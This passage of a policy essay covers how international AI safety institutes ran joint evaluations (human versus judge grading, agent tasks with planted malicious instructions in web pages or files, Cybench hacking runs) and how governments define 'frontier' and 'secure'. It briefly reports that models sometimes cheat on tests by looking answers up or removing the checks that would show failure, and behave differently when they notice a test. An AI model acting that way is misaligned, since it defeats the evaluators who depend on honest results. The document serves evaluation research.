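People rejected everything the judge rejected, but the judge missed about half of the first model's bad responses and nearly two thirds of the second's. Relying on the judge alone would have shrunk the gap between the models from 12.8 percentage points to 7.5 without changing their order.

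The human grades had weaknesses too. Japan's team noted that graders could see which model had written a response and what the judge had decided, which may have brought their grades closer to the judge's. Most languages had few graders. Korean reviewers often disagreed about borderline responses, and one reviewer sometimes changed their mind on a second reading. The two models' French and English answers about disabling copyright protection were similar, but only the French grader thought there was enough detail to act on.

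Many of these disagreements were about warnings. Models often said that something was illegal and then explained how to do it. The judge tended to accept such responses, while people often rejected them. The written guidelines didn't fully settle the matter. Under them, Canada's Cantonese grader was supposed to accept a response that explained how to make fake videos of a public figure, because it included a warning, but the grader thought this questionable. Elsewhere in the exercise, people rejected a response about testing a named person's hair for DNA, even though it included warnings.

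Translation could also change the test. One English prompt used the word "forge" in a request to copy handwriting, but the Malay version used a neutral word for copying. Another prompt was meant to get the model to breach the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The Cantonese grader applied Canadian law, under which it had expired in 2016, so complying with the prompt was no longer illegal.

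A model could pass a safety test because it misunderstood the prompt. One French prompt told the model to avoid technical subjects and then asked it to decode a scrambled sentence about the Moon landings. The model passed because it wrongly decoded the sentence as a question about the largest country in the world. In Telugu, graders marked many responses harmless because they were unrelated to the prompt. Canada's team wondered whether the tendency to give unrelated responses might be more dangerous in real use than the grades suggested.

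*Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, summarises a separate hacking strand of the exercise. The British institute ran Mistral Large on Cybench, a public set of 40 hacking tasks, and on a benchmark built by France. This time the members agreed on the prompts in advance, and found they spent less time reconciling results than in the pilot. For the language tests, they concluded that they needed to set more detailed grading rubrics beforehand.

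### Agents that commit fraud or leak data

By July 2025 the institutes were testing agents, which can call tools and take several steps on their own. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers two models that acted as agents and two others that judged them. The agents attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages, with simulated tools for services such as email and payments.

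The criteria for passing depended on the task. If the user asked for something malicious, the agent had to refuse. If the task was innocent but a web page or file contained a hidden malicious instruction, the agent had to ignore or reject the instruction without refusing the task. If the task was innocent but vague or risky, the agent had to complete it safely or ask for clarification.

The larger model passed 46% of the time on average and the smaller one 23%. These rates were much lower than those for conversation in the previous exercise, though the models and tasks had changed. The agents also often failed for reasons unrelated to safety, which lowered their pass rates. In English, they couldn't carry out about 30% of the innocent tasks.

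Incompetence had the opposite effect on tasks with hidden instructions. Both models did better in Farsi than in English when the user was innocent, even if somebody else had planted a malicious instruction. Canada's team suspected that the agents were worse at following Farsi instructions, including malicious ones, and expected them to become less safe in Farsi as they improved. The same weakness could therefore raise the pass rate on one kind of task and lower it on another. France's team concluded that a single overall pass rate was extremely difficult to interpret and that evaluators should report each kind of task separately.

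The report gives two pass rates for the larger model in English, 57.1% in Canada's section and 60% in France's. The difference may come from how each section counted tasks that graders couldn't assess. If the model passed 89 of 156 tasks, its rate is 57.1%, but leaving out eight tasks that couldn't be assessed would raise it to 60.1% (89 of 148).

People and judge models disagreed more than before. Disagreement rates ranged across languages from 15% to 36% for one judge and from 23% to 41% for the other, and were generally highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Agent transcripts are harder to grade than short answers, but part of the increase may also be because the institutes had moved the judges' verdicts off the main grading sheet so that they wouldn't influence the human graders.

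Disagreements were often about whether the task was harmful rather than the agent's behaviour. One judge model classed moving money from stolen accounts into a personal one as harmless. People also found some tasks ambiguous, such as sending personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. In other cases everyone agreed that the request was malicious, but the agent started the task and then stopped to ask a question. People failed the agent because it had partly complied, while some judge models passed it because it hadn't finished. The institutes recommended agreeing on the pass conditions for each ambiguous task before testing.

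### Which settings mattered for hacking?

In the hacking part of the agent exercise, the British and Australian institutes and the EU AI Office started from a common setup and then changed one thing at a time. They tested two open models, labelled E and F, on the 40 Cybench tasks and 79 easier tasks from the Intercode benchmark, with ten attempts at each task.

The choice of benchmark made by far the largest difference. In one set of runs, Model E solved 67.5% of the Intercode tasks and 10.5% of the Cybench tasks, while Model F solved 56.5% and 8.2%. The gap between the benchmarks resembles the one between Heron's two "cyber capability" scores.

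The institutes found no statistically significant effect from changing the prompts and tools. This seems to conflict with the pilot, where scores were several points higher with a better prompt. However, an agent that takes many steps can recover from a poor start. For example, when the testers removed the tool for running Python, the agents ran it from the command line. The institutes also tried only a couple of variations, and their margins of error were wide. Model F's average on Intercode did fall from 56.5% to 50.8% with one of the new prompts.

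Temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is, mattered for only one model. As the testers raised it from 0.55 to 1.15, Model E's average score on Intercode fell by about 39%, while Model F's hardly changed. (The report's summary of key findings swaps the two models.) Model F had other settings that stopped it from choosing very unlikely words, which probably limited the effect. Two institutes could therefore use the same temperature and still get very different amounts of randomness from their models.

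The number of attempts also mattered, as in the earlier example of a model that improved from 15% to 80%. Model F solved 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks on some attempts but not others, and Model E did the same on 39. Scores on all of these tasks would depend on how attempts were counted.

Reading the transcripts also revealed faults in the tests. The instructions for one Intercode task called a file "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py", which directly caused four of ten attempts to fail. Another task needed a file from the internet that the test environment couldn't reach, and both models failed it every time. A keyword search found signs of such problems in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. The search was crude, and a stronger model might have worked around most of the faults, but they may still have made Model F look weaker relative to Model E than it was.

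### Whose procedure was it?

The later exercises ran more smoothly than the pilot partly because the institutes divided the work. Singapore ran the main language and fraud tests on its own platform, wrote the grading guides and supplied a spreadsheet that calculated the results. The other institutes mostly handled translation, grading and analysis.

Adan and colleagues used the reports to record what each member did. In every exercise the lead institutes also ran the models. The reports record no model runs by Canada or Kenya in any of the three, although Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the agent exercise, which Singapore ran. The United States took no part in that exercise. The records don't show whether members chose these roles or lacked the means to do more.

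This weakens the evidence that the institutes can now get comparable results on their own. The exercises show that members can work within one procedure when a lead institute sets it and runs the tests. Only the pilot tested whether separate teams would get the same number, and their numbers differed at first.

### The consensus points of February 2026

The members met in San Diego in December 2025 and then agreed on a list of principles, which the AI Security Institute published the following February. Under these principles, evaluators should decide what they are testing before they start, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat them, and report each evaluation separately. They should also check transcripts for faults, state how uncertain the results are, and consider different languages and cultures. Most of these principles follow directly from problems in the exercises.

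The members had not settled how much to disclose about tests of dangerous capabilities, how flexible report templates should be, or which measurements to prioritise. Nor had they agreed whether evaluators should use risk models, meaning theories of how the thing they measure could lead to real harm. Without such a theory, an institute can measure how often a model solves hacking tasks but can't easily explain what score should cause concern.

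Some members published their own answers in July, which the AI Security Institute summarises. Canada's institute argued for as much openness as possible, except about things like weapons-related test questions and details of jailbreaks. France's institute advised evaluators with few resources to ask first which decision the result would inform, and what result would change that decision.

The American account of the February agreement, NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), presents it as a consensus on automated evaluations, a narrower subject than the British title suggests. It adds that the consensus reflects many of CAISI's existing efforts, and that CAISI will continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network. The two governments agreed that results need error bars, though they evidently want different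 things from the Network.

### The July 2026 guidance

In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science finished a guidance document that turns some of these principles into instructions. It is for outside evaluators who run existing tests on language models and use software to grade the answers.

Its central rule, that scoring must stay the same while prompts and settings may vary with the aim of the test, helps in interpreting the pilot's reading scores. The British score of 73.3 shows how Llama responds to a plain request, while the American 82.7 is a better estimate of how well it can do. Neither score is a mistake, provided the institute reports which of these it measured.

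An evaluator who adjusts prompts to get a model's best performance can easily overestimate its ability. Suppose the evaluator tries 20 prompts on 75 questions, and the model's true success rate is 60% with each prompt. If chance affects each score independently, the best of the 20 scores will be around 70%, and reporting it would overstate the model's success rate by about ten points.

To prevent this, the Network recommends splitting the questions into three separate sets. Evaluators use perhaps two to five questions to explore how the model behaves and 70–80% to tune the prompts and settings. They don't look at the remaining 20–30% until the final test. In the example, the winning prompt's score would then fall back to about 60% on the unseen questions.

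Setting questions aside for tuning makes the final test less precise. If only 25 of 100 questions remain for the final test, the standard error doubles, from about 5 percentage points to about 10. Cybench is so small that a quarter of its tasks is only ten. However, the Network treats the percentages as a rule of thumb and notes that a very large benchmark wouldn't need so much tuning data.

The guidance also tells evaluators to make their own split if a benchmark doesn't come with one. If Northern and Southern each made their own split and tested on 25 questions, their scores could easily differ by more than 20 points by chance alone. They could avoid most of this difference by agreeing on one split and keeping it private.

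Much of the rest of the guidance is about keeping records. Evaluators should keep the exact version of the test code and the full logs of what the model did and how the judge model graded it. They should label each log so that nobody mistakes a trial run for the final one. Full logs can show problems that a summary score would not. According to the guidance, models sometimes cheat, for example by looking up the answers online or removing the checks that would show they had failed, and they may behave differently when they notice a test.

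For details on reading logs, the Network refers evaluators to *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (2026), a paper by researchers from the British and American institutes and elsewhere. The joint exercises support the emphasis on logs, since the pilot teams found the faulty maths scores by reading them, and later testers found the misnamed file the same way.

The advice on catching degraded copies of a model looks weak. The advice is to use the five exploratory questions to check that results roughly match the developer's published scores, but five questions are too few to show this. A model with a true success rate of 60% will get two or fewer right about 32% of the time, and a degraded model could get four right by luck.

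### How it relates to NIST AI 800-2

The Network's guidance is a companion to NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, which CAISI released as a draft for public comment in early 2026. The Network takes three design principles from the draft: results should be comparable, test conditions should resemble real use, and evaluators should keep costs under control. It also refers readers to the draft for more on choosing benchmarks, writing test code and testing agents. It adds advice mostly for outside evaluators, especially on capability elicitation.

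The Network uses the term "capability elicitation" for what NIST calls "performance optimisation". The Network mentions NIST's term without further explanation, which is enough because both terms describe the procedure itself. An evaluator who adjusts prompts on one set of questions and reports scores on another does the same thing under either name.

Readers could still think "performance optimisation" means making a product better. But a glossary entry solves that problem, and nobody's legal duties depend on the term.

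### What the guidance leaves undefined

The guidance's glossary has 27 entries, but none for "frontier" or "secure". The guidance explains "frontier" briefly in a passage about choosing benchmarks, where it advises evaluators of frontier models to take particular care that a benchmark isn't so easy that all the best models score near the top.

Nothing else in the guidance depends on the word "frontier". If an evaluator wrongly decided that a model wasn't at the frontier, the likely harm would be a test that was too easy, which would soon be clear from the scores. The joint exercises didn't depend on the word either. The institutes learned as much from testing Gemma 2 as from testing larger models, though it was almost certainly below every legal threshold. With 27 billion parameters, it would have needed about 62 trillion training tokens to reach even the EU's compute threshold.

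The gap around "secure" is more serious. The glossary defines safeguards and sandboxing, which relate to misuse and containment, but the guidance excludes the tests that would show whether either works. It leaves out attacks on safeguards (even automated ones), tests of agents, tests of how models tend to behave, and studies of how much a model helps people carry out harmful tasks. The Network has therefore agreed on how to test a model for dangerous knowledge, but not on how to test whether a user can get the model to help.

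This may only reflect the order of work. Automated question-and-answer tests are the easiest to standardise, and the Network expects new evaluators to start with them. It says it may cover the other kinds later. Attacks are also harder to standardise because a good attacker changes tactics after each failure, and institutes have reason to keep successful methods secret.

The exercises suggest that definitions are a difficulty here too. The teams could share their logs, find the fault and get almost the same score on maths problems with one right answer, but graders still disagreed about whether a response enabled harm, even after detailed guides and long discussions. A general definition of "secure" would probably not have settled many of those cases, because the graders disagreed about narrower questions, such as whether a warning excuses the instructions that follow it.

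The members plan to work on best practice for agents next. Among other things, they will have to decide whether an agent that begins a fraud and then stops to ask for more details has passed.

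## Why have governments and institutes not agreed on definitions?

The disagreement has at least five plausible causes, each of which explains only part of it. Legislators and evaluators need definitions for different purposes, AI advances faster than parliaments amend laws, part of the American definition is classified, companies and governments gain or lose depending on where a definition draws the line, and some of the words have become political.

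### Legal lines and test constructs

Most countries set a legal age of adulthood, usually 18, because a shopkeeper can check a date of birth. Some 17-year-olds are more mature than some 20-year-olds, so a psychologist studying maturity would use interviews or tests to measure it directly. Nobody regards this difference as a failure by legislators and psychologists to agree on the word "adult".

People also need different things from a definition of "frontier". A company wants to know whether a law will apply before it pays for a training run, while a tester wants to know exactly which ability to measure. Legal categories also need procedures that a measurement doesn't. De Mooy wants a developer that loses a federal decision to get written reasons and a right of appeal. De Mooy also wants every review to end in one of a fixed set of outcomes, from permission to proceed to restriction under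 a named legal power. If an institute only finds that a model solved 40% of some tasks, the developer may dispute the method but has no decision to appeal.

One legal text can serve both purposes, as the EU's AI Act does by combining a definition based on capability with a presumption based on compute. For the United States, De Mooy suggests pairing a public screening measure with classified tests, much as export controls on hardware already use public measures such as processor speed.

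Different jobs explain why a statute differs from a testing manual, but bodies with the same job also disagree. The EU and California both wrote laws for developers with thresholds based on training compute, but the thresholds differ by a factor of ten. The NSA and CAISI both examined the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 and described them in ways that supported opposite decisions.

### Slow laws

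Governments are slow. In May 2024, Germany signed a statement in Seoul supporting the creation of AI safety institutes. It did not formally decide to set up its own until 8 June 2026, according to LawAI's *Germany Establishes an AI Security Institute* (2026). In those two years, a model crossed the American compute threshold for the first time, and several US states wrote, passed or rewrote their frontier laws.

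A fixed number goes out of date quickly at that pace. Suppose again that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After *t* years, a threshold meant to catch that ability is too high by a factor of 3ᵗ, which is 9 after two years. To keep the error below a factor of two, officials would have to revise the threshold every

log 2 / log 3 ≈ 0.63 years

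or about every seven and a half months. California reviews its definition once a year, and the reviewers can only recommend a change.

President Biden's order set the American threshold at 10²⁶ at the end of October 2023, and EU negotiators settled on 10²⁵ about six weeks later, so the thresholds don't differ because one of them went out of date. The European threshold covered GPT-4, which was already on the market, while the American one covered no existing model. The Europeans probably wanted duties for the strongest models of the day, and the Americans notice of the next generation.

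The pace of AI development explains even less of the disagreement over "secure". NIST's definition dates from 2023, and newer models have not made it wrong, but other people use the same word to mean different things.

The US government has also shown that it can define a category quickly. Its order creating the "covered frontier model" came about two months after Anthropic announced Mythos. Other governments find this definition the hardest to use because they can't read it.

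### Secrecy and allied access

The federal framework is unpublished, so allied governments are uncertain about its terms too. In August 2026 it was unclear whether any foreign government could be a "trusted partner" with early access to models, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*. The EU declined to comment and the UK didn't respond.

American legislators knew little more. According to Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules*, five senators asked the administration on 3 August what standards determine whether a model poses a national security risk, and requested an unclassified answer within 30 days. In mid-October, Conner still considered it an open question whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

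By then the British institute knew it could easily lose access to new models. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models, according to a Politico report cited by Stan (2026) in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. Anthropic had already limited its Mythos 5.1 model to American organisations. This was the second time in a month that the company had not submitted a model to the British testers, according to Kelly (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute*.

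A senior administration official said that American review came first for "every new frontier model". Outsiders could not tell which models that meant. A British tester who was refused a model couldn't know whether it had met the classified threshold or officials were using "frontier" loosely.

The reversal that The Straits Times reported in October restored the earlier voluntary arrangement but did not give the institute a right to any model or access to the American criteria.

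Some of this caution is reasonable. In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, Thurnherr (2025) sorted information held by the British and American institutes by how safely they could share it with the Network. She considered whether the information might be a company's property, and whether a leak could help somebody build stronger AI or misuse it.

| Information | Thurnherr's advice |
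|---|---|
| Evaluation standards, including which models to test and how | Share by default |
| Definitions of an AI incident | Share by default |
| Detailed test methods, including ways to draw out dangerous abilities | Decide case by case |
| Results of pre-release tests, shared after release | Decide case by case |
| Results of pre-release tests, shared before release | Don't share with the Network by default |
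| Access to unreleased models | Don't share with the Network by default |

One reason for the last two rows is that a developer might stop cooperating if its unreleased results reached a competitor through a foreign institute. Thurnherr says institutes might still share such information with one or two trusted allies.

Britain and Canada seem to have chosen that route. On 13 October 2026 they renewed an agreement to exchange information about frontier AI. Sensitive reporting is to go through "appropriate Five Eyes channels", according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). The Five Eyes are the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which have shared intelligence for decades. Four of them belong to the Network, but its other six members, including France, Japan and the EU, are outside those channels. The most sensitive findings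 may therefore never reach those six, even if the whole Network uses the same vocabulary.

Thurnherr's table is also evidence against secrecy as a general explanation, because definitions are among the safest things to share. One of her examples of an evaluation standard is "Which models should be tested?" The EU and the American states published their compute thresholds in full and still disagree. Even the NSA could probably publish the kinds of cyber ability it looks for while keeping its tasks and passing score secret, much as De Mooy proposes.

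Secrecy hinders sharing results more than it hinders agreeing on definitions. For example, De Mooy notes that the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its reports only days after the June order.

### Who gains from each line?

A definition determines who has to publish reports, pay auditors or wait for a government review. The developers of Gull, Wren and Albatross, the three invented models from earlier, would each want a different definition. Gull took a lot of compute to train but is mediocre, so its developer would favour a test of capability. Wren is small and unusually good at hacking, so its developer would favour a compute threshold and could point out that compute is easy to check in advance. Albatross is large, strong and open, so its developer would want an exemption for open models, perhaps arguing that defenders need tools they can run themselves. All three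 positions have a reasonable technical argument behind them, so the argument alone doesn't show whether a developer chose its position out of principle or self-interest.

The federal framework's exemption for open models is a real example of that difficulty. According to Axios, Nvidia staff took part in the White House's August meetings on the framework. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, advocates open-source AI and had met President Trump and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick the week before. No published evidence shows that Nvidia brought about the exemption, though the timing suggests it might have. The exemption also has a practical justification.

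Being inside the category can also benefit a company. RUSI says early cooperation with the US government may help a company win contracts and keep competitors out, so being named a trusted partner could be worth more than avoiding the review. De Mooy counts roughly 100 organisations with early access to the restricted models, finds no published criteria for joining them, and describes the arrangement as an industrial policy without accountability. The Center for American Progress worries that a president could hold back one company's model while letting a competitor's through. It does not claim this has happened, but a secret definition would make such favouritism hard to detect.

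Vague wording can also suit companies. The EU's Code of Practice asks them to give outside evaluators "appropriate access" but doesn't define the term. According to RUSI, developers are reluctant to open their models to the EU AI Office because it is also their regulator. A precise definition of access would make that reluctance harder to defend.

Governments also have industries to protect. The American official's first reason for reviewing models before the British did was "Because they're American companies". In September 2026 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that governments should avoid new international structures that could constrain innovation, according to the law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026). Europe is meanwhile trying to depend less on American developers. RUSI describes a European Commission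 package on technological sovereignty and a British industrial coalition, including BAE Systems and Thales UK, that plans a "fully sovereign frontier AI model". A government funding a national champion has some reason to avoid a definition that puts heavy duties on that company.

California doesn't fit this explanation very well. It is home to several of the leading developers, yet it was the first American state to regulate them, which a government concerned only with protecting local industry would be unlikely to do. New York then rewrote its law to match California's, which removed some models from its coverage but spared companies from working with two definitions. Thurnherr similarly argues that closer agreement between the institutes would save domestic companies from conflicting demands. RUSI argues that a shared standard for access would help companies resist pressure from governments,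 because no company would have to negotiate alone.

Parties can have an interest in agreeing on a definition, particularly when it commits them to little. In Seoul, sixteen competing companies accepted one definition of "frontier AI", but the definition was loose and their commitments were voluntary. They would probably have argued much longer over a definition that decided which of them had to pay for a yearly audit.

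### "Safety", "security" and "Super Intelligence"

The word "safety" has been disappearing from official names. MLex reported one case under the headline *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'*. Germany based its new institute on a statement about AI safety science, but its National Security Council made the decision and the body will be called an AI Security Institute. "Frontier" has critics too. An article in Just Security calls "frontier models" "a bit of tech jargon with its own sketchy origin story".

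President Trump went much further on 29 September 2026, when he told federal agencies in Executive Order 14434 to use "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents this as replacing one term with another. Existing statutes, regulations and contracts keep the old term.

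The order takes its definition of "Super Intelligence" from an existing law's definition of artificial intelligence. It covers any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set, which includes spam filters. In the industry, "superintelligence", written as one word, usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond that of the best human minds.

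The two meanings of "superintelligence" could be confused in legislation. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress in early December to ban superintelligence. He presumably did not mean to ban ordinary AI such as spam filters. Representative Ted Lieu used the term in a third way, predicting that Congress would reserve "SI" for frontier language models at or close to the level of superintelligence.

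Agencies have adopted the new term "Super Intelligence" unevenly. Giella found a State Department page that called a programme a Super Intelligence effort but used "AI" four times further down. A Department of Energy announcement about Super Intelligence listed twelve projects, half of them with "AI" in their names. California's governor ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". President Trump has called people who still use the old term "the enemy", so the choice of term has become a sign of political loyalty.

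The practical damage to testers has been small so far. A foreign institute that receives an American report on "SI evaluation" can replace "SI" with "AI" without changing the meaning. Wiley is more concerned about the effects as federal terms diverge from those in international standards, state laws and companies' compliance programmes. NIST, which writes many of the documents that other countries consult, has said it is updating its communications to include the new term.

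Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, reported that the order gave the science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition. That put the deadline at 28 November. According to Wiley, the proposal will include possible changes to the statutory definition of AI. If Congress adopted a narrower definition, "SI" and "AI" would no longer cover the same systems, and replacing one term with the other would produce errors. Giella's article of 6 December still gives only the borrowed definition.

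Renaming an institute doesn't have to stop its work either. After the US AI Safety Institute became CAISI, many expected it to turn from safety to acceleration. But it evaluated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and, in 2026, signed new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. Under the October agreement, Britain's Security Institute and Canada's Safety Institute plan to explore coordinated evaluations despite their different names. A new name matters more when it comes with new tasks, as it did at CAISI, but those tasks determine what the institute tests, and they could have changed without the name.

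### China's own terms

China is outside the Network, and its main rules for generative AI depend on how a service is used rather than how capable its model is. The Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China and contain neither a compute threshold nor a category of frontier models. A provider must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm if the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. A chatbot with modest capabilities and millions of users can therefore face duties that a far more capable model used only inside a company does not.

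The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so the dispute over whether a British institute should have "Safety" or "Security" in its name would be hard to express in Chinese. China's cybersecurity standards committee used the word in the Chinese titles of both its "basic security requirements" for generative AI, published in February 2024, and its "AI Safety Governance Framework", published that September.

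The February document sets unusually definite pass marks. A model must refuse at least 95% of the test questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer. Even if British testers adopted those percentages, their results would not be comparable with Chinese ones, because the first group of risks in the document is content that violates "core socialist values", which includes inciting people to subvert the state. A model that passes a British test because it refuses to help with a weapon could still fail the Chinese test for criticising the government.

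That difference exists because the two governments want to prevent different things, so a better translation wouldn't remove it. Their concerns overlap more on catastrophic risks. The Chinese company Zhipu.ai signed the Seoul commitments, including their definition of frontier AI, and a 2025 revision of the governance framework covers weapons and loss of human control.

Institutes can also test Chinese open-weight models without any agreement on terms, as CAISI did with DeepSeek's. They have good reason to do so. RUSI reports that Alibaba's Qwen is the most downloaded model family on the Hugging Face platform and that Singapore's national AI programme builds on it. Closed Chinese models are harder to test, because an outside institute can usually access only the public version.

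### What better drafting could fix

Clearer drafting can help most with the confusion over words. Executive Order 14434, for example, ties "Super Intelligence" to an existing definition in one sentence, which is all a foreign reader needs to translate the term. Legislators could also avoid using the same word for a legal category and a measured ability. They could name the category after the rule that creates it, as the EU does with "systemic risk", and let testers name the specific ability they measure.

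It can also help with speed by letting officials change a threshold without a new law. The EU has that power but has left its threshold at 10²⁵, so officials also have to want the change. Secrecy would be less of an obstacle if the NSA published a list of the abilities that concern it. An allied institute could then test for the same abilities, though it still couldn't tell whether a particular model was covered.

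Allies' access depends mostly on trust. The White House asked companies to hold back their models because they were American and because it wanted to secure American systems first. Both reasons would have applied even with a perfect definition of "frontier".

Clear drafting may even sharpen a conflict of interests, because a company can see when a precise line puts it on the wrong side. Thurnherr, like Adan and colleagues, accepts that governments may want to set their own limits on risk, but she thinks they can still discuss evidence about how likely a given harm is.

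There are also reasons not to settle everything too soon. Thurnherr warns that an institute may find it harder to correct a strategy once others have adopted it, and that too much sharing could leave every institute relying on the same methods. In the Network's first joint test, Singapore's team found the fault in its scoring only because two other institutes had run the maths test separately. If all three had used Singapore's software from the start, they would have got the same wrong result.

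## What would a shared vocabulary change in testing and monitoring?

Suppose a large American company uses 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train Kestrel, a closed model that turns out to be as good at hacking as any other model. Kestrel exceeds the compute thresholds in the EU and California, and it is almost certainly a covered frontier model in Washington, so nobody needs to argue about whether it is at the frontier. Governments would still differ in how they treat it at nearly every step from the start of training to the first update after release. A shared vocabulary would remove some of those differences.

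### From the training run to the test report

The company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that Kestrel will pass 10²⁵ operations, in practice around the start of training. If the run takes 100 days at a constant speed, Kestrel passes the European threshold on day 5 and the Californian one on day 50. California doesn't require the company to announce either event. Under SB 53, as reproduced by AGORA, the company publishes its first report on Kestrel when it deploys the model. It also sends the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of any catastrophic risks from using its models internally. The US federal government and the British institute learn about Kestrel early only if the company chooses to tell them. A common threshold would save the company some legal work, but it wouldn't entitle other governments to hear about the model as early as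 the Commission does.

Access to the model differs more. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the voluntary Code of Practice, normally requires developers to use independent evaluators. They should get the version with the fewest safeguards where appropriate, enough computing time, and at least 20 business days for most tests. The Commission has also been able to request access itself since August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The American order offers the government up to 30 days of access, while SB 53 only requires large developers to describe how they use outside assessors.

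Twenty business days is about 28 calendar days, so the European and American periods are nearly the same length. If testers take turns, the company waits 58 days, compared with 30 if they work at the same time. A shared definition of "pre-release access" could specify the version, safeguards, computing budget and number of days, so that every institute could ask for the same thing. Governments would still have to decide who tests first.

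The next step is to establish which version of Kestrel the testers have. California's public report doesn't have to give a version number, while the European one must describe each version on the market and how their safeguards differ. Institutes could easily fix this by recording a hash of the weights file, a short fingerprint computed with a standard formula that changes if anything in the file does. However, an institute that tests Kestrel through the company's servers can't compute the hash itself and has to trust the company. The filters, tools and standing instructions are not in the file, so they need their own entries.

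A shared vocabulary would probably help most with describing the test. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, from an industry body, separates three kinds of evaluation by their purpose:

- A maximal capability evaluation measures the most a model can do before the developer adds safeguards.
- A safeguard evaluation measures how much harmful ability remains once the safeguards are on.
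- An uplift study compares people who have the model with people who have only other resources, such as web search.

Suppose Kestrel solves 60 of 100 intrusion tasks with its safeguards off, and testers can get it to solve only 8 with them on. In a separate trial, 25% of novices with Kestrel complete a simulated attack, compared with 15% of novices with web search. A headline could give 60%, 8% or 10 percentage points as Kestrel's "cyber risk". The Forum's labels would show that these figures measure different things, and would have prevented the confusion over Heron's toxin scores of 70 and 10.

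Other terms need more care. The Network's "capability elicitation" covers what a model can do, while the EU's "model elicitation" also covers what it tends to do. An evaluator might find the most damaging attack Kestrel can carry out without checking whether it ever attacks anyone unprompted. That test would meet the Network's definition but only part of the EU's.

The verdict depends on which harms count. The EU's chapter requires developers to assess risks from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. Under SB 53, a risk is catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Manipulation isn't on its list of causes, so Kestrel's ability to sway voters would hardly matter under SB 53, though it would under the EU's chapter. SB 53 also includes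 cyberattacks only where the model acts without meaningful human oversight. An attack in which a criminal closely directed Kestrel might therefore fall outside the definition, even though many cyber evaluations are designed around that scenario.

The laws and companies also measure risk against different baselines. SB 53 disregards information that is publicly available in a similar form, unless the only other source is another foundation model. Kestrel's developer therefore couldn't excuse a dangerous answer by showing that a rival model gives it too. Under the jailbreak scale that Anthropic drafted with its partners, the same fact would reduce the score to zero. Using the phrase "additional risk" in both documents wouldn't resolve this, because the baselines would still differ.

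Finally, somebody has to report the results. The EU AI Office receives the test methods, scores and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five isn't many. In the Network's hacking tests, a keyword search found signs of faults in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. At those rates, five random failed attempts would include at least one faulty one with probability

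1 − 0.87⁵ ≈ 0.50 or 1 − 0.60⁵ ≈ 0.92

and the reader would still have to notice the fault. The AI Office can ask for more samples. The Californian public gets only a summary, from which the company can remove trade secrets and sensitive security details.

According to the AI Security Institute's summary, Canada's institute advises evaluators to state clearly what a test was for and how they ran it, because this builds trust and makes results easier to compare. Evaluators can still withhold details that could help attackers or end up in training data. This advice would suit both kinds of report, and a shared template could include a line for what evaluators withheld and why.

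### When does an updated model count as a new one?

Companies keep changing models after release. Suppose the developer of a model called Kestrel gives it a web browser in April. In June the developer loosens a filter that has been blocking too many honest programmers, and in September it trains Kestrel further on code, using another 10²⁵ operations.

Under California's law, a company must publish a new report for a "substantially modified version". But each company's own framework defines "substantially", so if two companies made the same three changes, one might publish three reports and the other none. The European chapter gives more guidance. It requires a developer to update its report if a change materially undermines the developer's case that the risks are acceptable, and it lists further training, new tools and more computing time per answer as changes that might do so. If the developer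 makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the assessment before releasing the change. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, summarises the trigger as a "significant update".

The Frontier Model Forum recommends retesting safeguards after further fine-tuning, a change to the safeguards or the addition of a tool, so all three of Kestrel's updates would call for retesting. A rule based only on compute would probably not require it for any of them. The September update used 5% of the original training compute, far below the one-third threshold that the Commission uses when another company modifies a model, and the other two used none.

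A lawyer who asks whether a model is "new" wants to know whether the company owes another report, while a tester wants to know whether last month's score still applies. Loosening the June filter leaves the weights unchanged, so the capability score should still hold, but the safeguard score no longer does. A shared rule could state which earlier results each kind of change invalidates, without deciding whether Kestrel has become a new model.

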